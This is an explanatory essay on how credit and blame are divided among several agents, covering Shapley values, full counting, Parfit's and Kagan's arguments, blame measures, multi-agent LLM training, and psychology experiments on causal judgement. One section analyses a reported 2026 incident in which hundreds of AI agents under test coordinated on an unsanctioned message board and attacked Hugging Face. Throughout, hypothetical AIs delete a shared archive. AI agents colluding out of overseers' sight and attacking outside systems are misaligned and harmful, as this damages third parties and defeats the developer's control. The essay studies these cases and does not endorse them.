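In the preempted case, the colleague gets 50 for a deletion that never took place, because the formula depends on what the colleague would have done alone. The formula can also credit people for benefits they didn't produce. In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job in which any qualified applicant would produce a benefit of 100. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33, including the two who don't get the job. If the applicants were 99 copies of one AI, the organisation would get 99 and each copy about 0.01.

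Shares also depend on how we group the contributors. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations at clinics that the Indian government built. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one agent, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. In the joint archive case, the AI's approval might come from a team of three AI agents that must all agree. The team's share of the loss is 50 if it counts as one agent and 75 if it counts as three, so its operator would prefer to count it as one.

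Dividing an outcome into shares also requires deciding whether an AI counts as a contributor. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending full counting, compares paying a person $100 to deliver life-saving medicine with paying a robot to do it. If people share credit only with other people, the donor is credited with half a life for paying the person and a whole life for paying the robot. Under full counting, the donor is credited with one life either way.

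### Whether individual counterfactuals should add up

Effective altruists, who try to find the best ways of doing good and often support projects that need several organisations, have disagreed about these methods. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of Victoria, who discovers effective altruism through one organisation, finds effective animal charities through another, and gives those charities $1m. The money would not have gone to them without Victoria and both organisations. Counted in full, each of the three therefore contributed $1m, which adds up to $3m.

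Sempere argues that full counting is well defined but fails as a measure of impact when several people are involved. The counts can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so full counting gives neither of them any credit, while the Shapley value gives each of them half. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm, using an example in which ten people each replicate the language model GPT-2 and release it, and the first release alone would do damage of 10 million. Full counting assigns each person 0, while the Shapley value assigns each a loss of 1 million.

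Sempere's argument about budgets is stronger. Suppose saving a life takes a charity, a group that researches charities, someone who publicises the research and a donor, and each spends $5,000. Under full counting, each can report that it saved a life for $5,000. But saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000, which is the cost per life that each would report if they divided the credit into shares. If a different project needed 100 such contributors, each could still report $5,000 per life, and a funder comparing the reports would think the two projects cost the same per life. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* also recommends the Shapley value for cooperative work, arguing that people otherwise take too much credit.

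Defenders of full counting reply that individual counterfactuals are not meant to be summed. The loss would have been $1m without Victoria alone, and also $1m without Victoria and both organisations. These are answers to separate questions, and nothing in the definition implies that they add up. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges in the majority each made the difference to the same single victory.

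This reply resolves the supposed paradox, but it doesn't help anyone who has to divide a fixed sum. A reader of the essay comments that Leif Wenar, the philosopher it criticises, was discussing how to assign credit, whereas Parfit's view is a rule for making decisions. This distinction settles much of the dispute, because a funder paying four organisations for one saved life needs shares, while a donor deciding whether to give needs to know what the gift would change. However, Sempere also recommends the Shapley value for making decisions, because full counting can lead people to choose the wrong projects.

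### Two agents that fail to coordinate

In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. A joint project needs $2,000 and produces a benefit of 15. Each of them could instead fund a separate project that needs $1,000 and produces 10. The total benefit depends on both choices:

| | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds his own |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the joint project | 15 | 10 |
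| Alice funds her own | 10 | 20 |

If Alice expects Bob to fund the joint project, she counts the full 15 for joining him and 10 for funding her own project, so she joins. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both expectations are correct and neither can do better by switching alone, but they produce 15 when they could have produced 20. Equal shares avoid this, because each would count at most 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one. Similarly, if twenty people can complete either one joint project worth 100 or twenty separate projects worth 10 each, each person's share of the joint project is only 5, so they choose the separate projects and produce 200.

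But shares work here only because both people can still change their minds. If Bob has already sent his money to the joint project, Alice will still fund her own because her share of the joint one is only 7.5. The total is then 10 instead of 15, so counting by shares leads to a worse outcome, as it did in the second rescue mission.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* answers the coordination objection with an example of four rescuers who can save 100 people together or 50 each elsewhere. If one rescuer's departure would lead the others to leave too, full counting favors leaving, because that saves 200 people instead of 100. If the others will stay regardless, full counting favors joining them, which is correct because leaving would save only 50.

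That defends each rescuer's choice, but if all four decide at once and each correctly expects the others to join, they save 100 people when they could have saved 200. Parfit accepts that assessing single acts is not enough here and adds a requirement to ask what the group could have achieved. An operator that runs all four agents can solve this more easily by comparing the totals for each plan and assigning the tasks itself.

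The Shapley value can also handle the rescue missions if the calculation includes what people could have done elsewhere, as it does in some of Sempere's other examples. In the second mission, the rescuer with another option adds 50 when joining first, second or third, and 100 when completing the team. The rescuer's average contribution is 62.5 if they take part and 50 if they don't. In the first mission, a similar calculation gives 26 for standing on the platform and 28 for going elsewhere.

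Both answers are right because the rescuer's decision changes only what the full group achieves. An agent joins last in 1/n of the possible orders, so its Shapley value changes by 1/n of the change in the total (50/4 = 12.5 in the second mission and 10/5 = 2 in the first). This version therefore ranks the options as full counting does. It also has the same weakness. If Bob is funding the joint project, Alice's value is 7.5 for joining him and 5 for funding her own project, so they can still end up with 15.

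### Training agents by difference or by share

Developers face the same choice when they train language-model agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses full counting for one member of a team that solves maths problems. One agent, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and another, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score the Solver gets without help. It is positive if the help turned a wrong answer into a right one, negative if it did the reverse, and 0 if the Solver would have been right anyway.

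The zero is meant to keep a Thinker from earning rewards for useless reasoning, which could happen if both agents received the joint score and the Solver was good enough alone. The Solver's reward is calculated differently because removing the Solver would leave no answer. It combines the team's score with the Solver's own score without help.

Li and colleagues compared this with giving both agents the joint score. On the benchmark MATH500, four models scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher with the new method under one training algorithm. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, one model's score rose from 20% to 35% and another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. Each result comes from a single run, and the new method used extra computation, so the evidence for it is weak. Removing the Thinker from three trained teams lowered their MATH500 scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points. The Thinker therefore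 made a small difference on average, although it had written reasoning for every answer.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, divide consequences equally among the decisions of one agent rather than among several agents. In their example, a user asks for one item and the agent selects another at step 1. At step 2 it checks the stock of the wrong item. The mismatch is visible by step 3, but the agent carries on and corrects the item only at step 4. A separate language model reviews the log and judges each decision by what the agent could see at the time. Steps 1 and 3 each bear half of the penalty for the wrong item, and step 2 bears none. The reward for the repair at step 4 cannot exceed half of the penalty at step 1, so the agent gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them.

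Diao and colleagues call the equal division a convention because a log with two errors and a failure does not show whether the failure was overdetermined or required both errors. The Shapley value would also give each error half in either case.

The trained agents scored higher than the other models tested on five of six tool-use benchmarks, at both model sizes. When the researchers assigned the whole consequence to every responsible decision instead of dividing it, performance fell on both benchmarks they tried. This favours dividing a consequence over assigning it in full several times. It is not evidence against full counting, which would assign the consequence to neither error if each was enough alone to cause it.

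The two methods also need different evidence. Li and colleagues can run the Solver again without the Thinker, whereas Diao and colleagues work from a single log. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also estimate Shapley values from a single log, by tracing which agents supplied the content behind each scored part of an answer. If a part needed content from two agents, each gets half the credit for it. With three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than running every combination of agents and ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.81). In more complex teams, disrupting some agents that contributed little to the answer caused large drops in the score. A developer who removed agents with small shares could therefore remove one that the team depends on.

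## Judging groups of acts when no single act makes a difference

Full counting leads to the right choice in both of Parfit's rescue missions, but it has a strange implication when two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference, so neither harms the victim. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit accepts that neither harms the victim but argues that both still act wrongly. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

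Parfit's rule picks the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted otherwise. Neil Feit built on this rule to define joint harm. In the overdetermined and preempted archive cases, the smallest group is the AI and the colleague together. In the joint case, each agent is a smallest group alone, so considering groups adds nothing.

Parfit accepts that a preempted cause can belong to the group. If X poisons someone and Y kills the victim before the poison works, both belong. But Y does not belong if Y acts only because the victim is already doomed. Suppose the colleague has scheduled a deletion that nobody can stop. The AI deletes the archive two steps early only to free space that will save another team's database, and would have left the archive alone if the colleague had not scheduled the deletion. The smallest group is then the colleague alone. The AI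 runs the same command whether or not its choice depends on the colleague's schedule, so the deletion log isn't enough to determine who belongs to the group. An investigator also has to know what the AI would have done if the colleague had made no plans.

### Too many smallest groups

More than one group often satisfies the rule. Suppose ten approvals are enough to delete an archive and twenty agents approve. Eleven refusals would have saved the archive, so each of the 167,960 possible groups of eleven satisfies the rule. Every approver belongs to many of these groups, but the full group of twenty is not one of them. We could count anyone who belongs to at least one smallest group, which gives a sensible answer here but requires an additional rule.

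The members may also know nothing of one another. Two people who happen to shoot at the same moment are not acting together in any ordinary sense. A member who refrains alone still changes nothing, so it is hard to say what the group's wrongdoing requires of each member. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) asks whether each member inherits the group's duty and, if so, what a member should do when that duty conflicts with an individual duty.

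Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft. It distinguishes objective wrongness, which depends on all the facts, from subjective wrongness, which depends on what the agent had reason to believe. The two shooters together act objectively wrongly, but neither does so individually. Parfit credits the philosopher Frank Jackson with the underlying point that a group can have an alternative that no member has alone. This is not contradictory, since a group can be strong even if each member is weak.

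Blame, on this view, falls only on individuals and follows their beliefs:

- If the shooters fire at the same moment by coincidence, each expects to shorten the victim's life, and each is as guilty as any other murderer.
- If they agreed to fire together, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because the agreement made the other's shot more likely.
- If they made no agreement but each expects the other to fire, each should hold fire as long as there is any chance that the other will too. Holding fire can't make things worse and might save the victim.
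- If each is certain that the other will fire, only their motives remain to be judged.

The last case is the hardest to accept. Two AIs would both be blameless for destroying an archive if they correctly predicted each other's deletions and had no bad motive, even though each was free to leave the archive alone.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees avoid that result in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012). On their account, someone is responsible for an outcome if their act was a cause of it under the NESS test and they had an alternative that was less likely to be a cause. Both AIs meet these conditions, because each deletion was sufficient and each AI could have done nothing. The colleague who arrives at step 5 doesn't meet them, because the late command causes nothing. This account makes each AI responsible without appealing to a group, but it doesn't give either AI a reason to expect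 that holding back would help.

### The chance of being decisive

In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) calls a situation a "collective harm case" when enough acts of some kind make things worse but no single act makes a difference. The inefficacy argument is that nobody in such a case has a reason, based on the outcome, to refrain.

Kagan replies that in most such cases a single act might make a difference. A shop orders chickens in batches. If every Tth purchase makes it order T more, each buyer has a 1 in T chance of causing the suffering of T chickens, so the expected effect of a purchase is one chicken's suffering. The buyer doesn't need to know T, because it cancels out. Like Parfit, Kagan rejects assigning each person an equal share of the harm. Gruber, in *Climate Change, Consequentialism, and Difficulties for the Participation-Adjusted Utility Solution*, also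 argues against dividing a group's harm among the participants.

The twenty approvals show when Kagan's argument works. Take one AI and ask how likely it is that exactly nine of the other nineteen agents will approve, since only then does its own approval decide the matter. Multiplying that chance by the loss of 100 gives the expected effect:

| What the AI expects of the other 19 | Chance that exactly 9 approve | Expected loss from its approval |
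|---|---|---|
| Every number from 0 to 19 is equally likely | 5% | 5 |
| Each approves with a 50% chance, independently | 17.6% | 17.6 |
| Each approves with a 90% chance, independently | 0.0004% | 0.0004 |

If all twenty approve, the average loss per approval is 100/20 = 5. The expected effect matches this average in the first row, where the AI has no idea how many others will approve. It is more than three times the average when the vote is likely to be close, and close to zero when the others are very likely to approve.

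In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) objects that people often know they are far from any threshold. In Budolfson's example, Richard sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts a month and always prints 20,000. He would print 25,000 next month only if he sold more than 18,000 this month. On Kagan's reasoning, buying a shirt should lead to about one more being printed. But if sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy one is about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by the 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 of a shirt.

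Budolfson adds that meat producers could protect themselves by raising so many surplus animals that no single purchase could affect production. The expected harm of each purchase would then fall to almost nothing, even as the industry became crueller. An operator could do the same with AI agents by running many more than a harmful task needs.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky has argued that some collective harms have no threshold. In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for anyone to notice. Together they cause agony, but there may be no single press that makes the pain worse, and then there is no probability of being decisive to calculate. Parfit answers that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, so each torturer slightly harms a thousand people. It seems right that a physical quantity such as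 disk space can change unnoticed, but it is more doubtful that an experience can.

Nefsky also criticises those who concede that a single act makes no difference and appeal to something else, such as fairness to the people who do their part. The concession is the problem, because it leaves unclear what the act is for. Nefsky proposes instead that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided that the act isn't superfluous. If it is still open whether enough agents will refuse, an AI's refusal can help to save the archive even if it turns out not to be decisive. Nefsky raises this kind of question about everyday choices, such as what to buy, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. But the proposal offers little to the two AIs that are certain of each other's deletions, because for them the outcome is no longer open.

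### How much a group could have done

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, measure a group's blame by how much its members could have reduced the chance of the outcome by coordinating, and at what cost:

group blame = (P₁ − P₂) × (N − c) / N

Here P₁ is the probability of the outcome as things stood, P₂ is its probability if the group had coordinated, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how much cost matters. The group's blame is the highest value across all feasible ways of coordinating.

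Their example is a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish die out if at least ten overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too. An earlier measure, applied to one agent at a time, gives each of them almost no blame. Under the group measure, the fishermen are very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, and hardly at all if no two of them speak the same language.

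Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the blame. Suppose the AI and the colleague are both certain to delete the archive, coordinating would cost them 20, and N is 100. The pair's blame is 1 × 80/100 = 0.8. Neither could have saved the archive alone, so each gets 0.4. The colleague also gets 0.4 in the preempted case, just as the Shapley value gave the colleague half of the loss itself. In the joint case, each gets 0.5 if refusing has no cost.

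In a longer example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill everyone wants, but five vote no and the bill fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that pressure from n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n. Pressure from all seven would have made the bill 45.3 percentage points more likely to pass, at a cost of 700. The reported results fit an N of 5,000, which gives 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390 for the group.

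This member's own blame also depends on how easily they could have switched their vote:

| Member's situation | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no, switching would cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Voted no, switching would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Voted no, thought the others only 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Even the member who voted yes gets some blame, for not putting pressure on the others.

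Dividing the blame brings back the problem that the group measure was meant to solve. If the fishermen's blame is 0.9 and they are all alike, each gets 0.009, which is almost nothing. The shares are this small because individual blame is required to add up to the group's. Parfit rejects that requirement in the 1988 draft, because two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve half the blame of a lone murderer. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge a similar objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which nobody can divide among the ingredients.

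### Seven hundred agents and one policy

Because one AI model can run as many copies, the choice between judging single acts and judging groups of acts is a practical one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same proportions held among the 700 attackers, about 665 of them were copies of the internal model.

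Nobody has re-run the episode with an agent removed, but removing one typical participant would probably have changed nothing. Its but-for score is therefore about 0, and 700 such scores still add up to about 0. The score might be low even for the agent that set up the main message board, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Some agents made discoveries that hundreds of others relied on, and removing one of those agents might have delayed or prevented the attack.

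A structural causal model can capture the effect of a shared policy, which removing one agent at a time misses. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 700 agents are copies of one model and that any 100 would have been enough for the attack. Let P be 1 if their shared policy is to join and 0 if it is to decline, and let each copy's act Aᵢ equal P. Setting one Aᵢ to 0 leaves 699 participants, so the attack still goes ahead, but setting P to 0 leaves none and prevents it. The policy therefore passes the but-for test, and the whole effect is attributed to it. A single copy's degree of responsibility is only 1/601, because 600 others would have to decline before its own choice mattered.

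Kagan's argument doesn't help with copies that always act alike. One copy is decisive only if exactly 99 of the others join, which never happens when either all of them join or none do.

The real agents did not all act the same way. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. The policy was therefore a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule, and its score depends on the tendency we compare it with. If the chance of joining had been 10%, about 53 of the 533 would have joined, which may or may not have been enough. The agents also assigned work to one another, so a lower tendency to join would have left fewer agents to recruit the rest.

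The two models need separate counterfactuals. If only the internal model's policy had been different, about 35 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would have remained. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to the internal model, which suggests that its policy made most of the difference, but METR could not test this because OpenAI had deactivated the model. If only Sol's policy had been different, the other 665 copies would probably have carried on, so Sol's score would be close to 0 even though its copies took part.

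One event came close to removing a whole group of agents. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. This fits the view that the agents made a difference as a group, but METR also attributes the fall to the attack's failure to produce what the agents were looking for.

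No copy chose the policy it shared with the others. OpenAI trained the model and launched the agents, so a score for the policy measures what the developer could have changed and doesn't show how much blame any one agent deserves. It is also more useful for training than a score for each copy, because training changes every future copy at once. A penalty based on removing one copy at a time would have been close to zero for almost all of the 700 and given the model hardly any reason to behave differently.

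## How people judge cause and blame in these cases

Arguments about actual causation often appeal to what most people would say, for example that in the preemption case the AI destroyed the archive and the colleague did not. Psychologists test such claims by describing an outcome with several contributors and asking participants to rate each contributor. The ratings rarely match the but-for test. The degree of responsibility matches them more closely, but people also consider who broke a rule, who else was available and whether a contributor was a machine.

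### Team games

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, tested the degree of responsibility, which falls as more must change before the outcome depends on someone's act. Each of 69 participants played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. In each round, the players counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, which participants saw for 12 seconds. Participants then saw how far off each answer was and rated every player's responsibility for the win or loss from 0 to 10. There were three versions of the game:

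- In the "sum" version, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6.
- In the "least" version, the team lost if its least accurate player was off by more than 2. Everyone had to do well for the team to win, and one bad answer was enough to lose.
- In the "most" version, the team won if at least one player got the exact answer.

Suppose a team loses the "least" version because two players, John and Toby, are each off by more than 2. The loss is overdetermined, and three ways of assigning responsibility give different results. The last column multiplies the degree of responsibility by 10 to fit the scale.

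| Player | Error | In proportion to error | But-for test | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The degree of responsibility predicted the ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. It was the best model for 52 participants, and the size of the error was best for the other 17. But the degree of responsibility treats small and large errors alike, whereas participants held players more responsible for larger errors.

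All the players had the same role in this game, so participants might have shared the blame among everyone who did badly. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested this by giving team members different roles. They asked 83 students about a cooking contest in which two chefs each make a starter, a third makes the main dish and a fourth makes the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter succeed, so the two starter chefs are substitutes for each other.

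A second experiment gave 61 students a clicking game with the same structure and asked them to rate blame from 0 to 10. These are the ratings for one of the two players whose roles matched the starter chefs':

| Who failed | Player's degree of responsibility | Mean blame |
|---|---|---|
| All four players | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| Everyone except the player's substitute | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| Everyone except one indispensable player | 1/2 | 6.00 |
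| Only the player and the substitute | 1 | 6.95 |

Three players fail in both the second and third rows, so sharing the blame equally would give the same rating in each. The ratings were 3.69 and 6.00, and the cooking contest produced a similar difference. But the ratings varied much less than the formula's values. A player whose success would have won the game received 6.95. When everyone failed, the same player received 5.75, or 83% of that rating, while the formula gives only a third.

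Participants also blamed the indispensable players more than the substitutes when everyone failed, although the formula gives all four a degree of 1/3. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people consider how many ways there were for someone to become decisive. The dessert would have been decisive if the main dish had succeeded along with either starter, which makes two ways. A starter would have been decisive only if the main dish and the dessert had both succeeded. Their revised formula is still 1/(k + 1), but with

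k = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

where each n is the number of changes needed along one route. The dessert chef has two routes of two changes each, so k is 1 and the degree rises to 1/2. The starter chefs have one route and stay at 1/3.

To test the revision, the researchers asked 40 people about a team that wins if player D succeeds and either player C or both A and B also succeed. When everyone fails, the original formula gives C and D the same degree, 1/2, while the revised one raises D's to 0.6. Participants rated D's blame at 19.25 out of 20, C's at 15.35, and A's and B's at about 13 each. When B succeeded, blame for C fell to 11.87, although the revised formula predicted no change.

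When everyone fails, the four ratings add up to about 61, on a scale that allowed each player at most 20, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of blame. In this respect their judgements resemble degrees of responsibility, which can add up to more than 1, rather than Shapley values.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals*, add a second influence, criticality, which is how important someone seems before anyone has acted. For example, when none of ten bystanders helps a victim, any one of them could have changed the outcome, but each seemed less important beforehand than a lone bystander would have. The researchers varied both influences in a new experiment, and the results supported a model that combines them. On this model, each of ten AIs should be held more responsible for a lost archive if the deletion required approval from all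 ten than if any one of them could have deleted it alone.

### When someone breaks a rule

None of these formulas takes into account whether the contributors were allowed to act as they did. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Causal superseding*, found that this affects even judgements about someone who broke no rule. In their study, 240 people read about Suzy and Billy, who enter an office at 9 am and set off a motion detector. Suzy is supposed to be there. Billy either is also supposed to be there or has been ordered to stay away. In one version, one person is enough to set off the detector, so the outcome is overdetermined. In the other, it takes two. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Suzy caused the detector to go off.

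| | Both people needed | Either person enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy is allowed in | 4.11 | 4.62 |
| Billy is not allowed in | 2.46 | 4.53 |

Billy's violation made Suzy seem less of a cause, but only when the detector needed both of them. Kominsky and colleagues argue that a violation makes people imagine the rule-breaker obeying the rule. If Billy had stayed away, Suzy would not have set off a detector that needs two people, so her entry no longer seems enough to produce the outcome. She would still have set off a detector that needs only one. An intuitive alternative is that people divide a fixed amount of causation, so attributing more to Billy leaves less for Suzy, but that would predict a drop with both kinds of detector.

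The effect does not depend on a wish to clear innocent people of blame. In another of their experiments, with 120 participants, two employees, Suzy and Billy, logged in to a computer at the same time and unexpectedly deleted some emails. In one version the emails contained dangerous viruses, so the deletion was welcome, but Suzy's rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when company policy forbade Billy to log in. The effect also appeared when nobody broke a rule but something unlikely happened. When winning a game required both a coin flip and a dice roll, participants rated the coin flip 5.19 if the dice roll was likely to succeed and 2.88 if it was not.

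Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, asked about the rule-breaker instead. They used the motion detector story and three others, including one about deleting information from a network, and analysed answers from 426 people. A second experiment, with 370 people, replaced the forbidden acts with unlikely events.

| Act or event rated | Both needed | Either enough |
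|---|---|---|
| Allowed act | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Forbidden act | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |

An abnormal act seems to people more of a cause when both acts are needed for the outcome, and less of a cause when either is enough. "Abnormal" here means forbidden or unusual, matching the two senses of "normal" in Halpern and Hitchcock's addition to the definition of an actual cause.

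Icard and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people repeatedly imagine how things might have gone:

1. They imagine the act either happening or not. They imagine it happening with probability P(C), which is higher the more normal the act is.
2. If they imagine that it did not happen, they keep the other act as it was and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether the act was necessary.
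3. If they imagine that it happened, they let the other act vary and check whether the outcome still follows. This tests whether the act was sufficient.

The act's causal strength is the proportion of checks that succeed:

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

When both acts are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is P(A), the probability of imagining the other act, so the strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). When either act is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is P(C).

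To apply this to the archive, suppose people imagine an allowed act 90% of the time and a forbidden one 10% of the time. The AI's causal strength is then:

| AI's act | Colleague's act | Joint case | Overdetermined case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Forbidden | Allowed | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Allowed | Forbidden | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The table reproduces the effect of a violation on the violator and on the other agent. It also predicts that, in the joint case, breaking a rule raises the AI's strength by only 0.08 if the colleague's act was allowed, but by 0.72 if the colleague broke a rule too. A later experiment with 1,008 participants found that a violation does add more when the other agent has also broken a rule.

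These results are hard to explain if people rate someone as a cause mainly because they blame them. Billy's violation is equally bad in both cases, but it lowers his causal rating when the detector needs only one person and raises it when the detector needs two. Blame may still play some part. Among the stories where both acts were needed, the violation raised the rating least in the one with a good outcome, perhaps because participants were reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with it.

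The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for the process proposed to explain it. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people imagine possibilities at random in this way, and a rival model has since fitted a detailed set of causal ratings better than the existing formulas.

### Who would have stepped in

In a preempted case, if one agent had not acted, another would have. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) studied how possible replacements affect judgments of responsibility. Their participants read about villages where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Each picture showed the three people who had helped to build a ship and the other villagers with the same trades. Participants rated each helper's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100.

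The researchers' counterfactual replacement model imagines that a helper, such as the carpenter, says no. The village then asks its other carpenters one by one, and the ship fails only if they all refuse. If each has a probability pᵢ of agreeing, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

and the helper's predicted responsibility falls in proportion to this number. With two other carpenters who would each agree 40% of the time, replaceability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

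Each of the three experiments had 100 participants, half of whom rated craftspeople and half of whom rated gears in a machine, where a spare gear could replace a broken one. The correlations compare the model with the average ratings.

| Experiment | What varied | Correlation for people | Correlation for gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of replacements, from 0 to 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Number of replacements, from 0 to 4, and how likely each was to be available | 0.91 | 0.92 |
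| 3 | As in experiment 2, but with at most 3 replacements, plus how likely the helper had been to be available | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The researchers estimated the probabilities from the ratings, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. In the first experiment, the best fit for people was a 40% chance that each replacement would agree. The fitted model predicts a rating of about 88 for a helper with no replacements, 77 with one, 70 with two and 66 with three.

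The second experiment makes it unlikely that participants just counted how many people shared a trade, which would be a simpler explanation. A helper with four replacements who were probably free scored 63.3, and one with four replacements who were probably busy scored 69.5. This difference is also a problem for the degree of responsibility, which depends on how many replacements there are and not on how likely each is to step in.

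Replaceability reduced responsibility only modestly. If we extend the model fitted to the first experiment to a helper who was certain to be replaced, it still gives a rating of about 60 out of 100, while the but-for test would give 0. For a colleague who had a 90% chance of deleting the archive anyway, the same model would give the AI about 62, compared with an expected but-for score of 10, ignoring the two steps' delay. This comparison is rough because every ship in the experiments was a success, whereas deleting the archive is a bad outcome. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for bad outcomes as well, but did not test this.

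Some participants ignored replacements. In the first experiment, 18 of the 50 people who rated craftspeople gave answers closer to a model that rates every helper the same. One explained that the ship needs all three trades, however many people are available.

The model also does not explain the effect of the helper's own availability in the third experiment. An older theory, counterfactual potency, multiplies the chance that the helper would have been unavailable by the chance that nobody would have replaced them. It implies that a helper who was always likely to take part deserves less responsibility. Participants tended to give such helpers more responsibility, though the effect was clear for gears and not reliable for people. Their comments suggest that they were guessing at effort and skill. Some assumed that a busy carpenter had put less work into the ship, while others assumed that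 busy carpenters must be good at their job.

Replaceability may help explain why people hold those who make decisions more responsible than those who carry them out. Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020), in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents*, described one company that made decisions about a faulty oil rig and another that installed it. Participants held the first company more responsible. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that the installer may seem easier to replace, since a company that has decided on a rig can hire someone else if the installer refuses. An AI agent that deletes files on a user's instructions is in the installer's position, and another copy of the same model could easily take its place.

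But the participants also seemed to judge those who made the decisions and those who carried them out by different standards. People often blame someone for a bad side effect without praising them for a good one. Gantman and colleagues found this asymmetry only for the decision-makers, which suggests that people judge those who carry out decisions less in moral terms. The replacement model leaves out such differences, as well as intentions and character.

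### A human and a machine at the wheel

Awad et al. (2020) studied how people judge a human and a machine that both make mistakes. In their stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver steers, and the other is on standby to correct errors. Either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on separate scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. For the machine, participants rated either the car or the company that made it.

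When the driver at the wheel was avoiding the pedestrian and the standby driver wrongly intervened, participants mostly blamed the standby driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, the driver at the wheel was about to hit the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 people. In three further studies, the gap was between about 3 and 11 points.

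The second study shows what sharing the car did to the machine's rating:

| Machine's role | Machine's rating |
|---|---|
| Only driver | 75.6 |
| Steering, with a human on standby | 59.5 |
| On standby, with a human steering | 48.5 |

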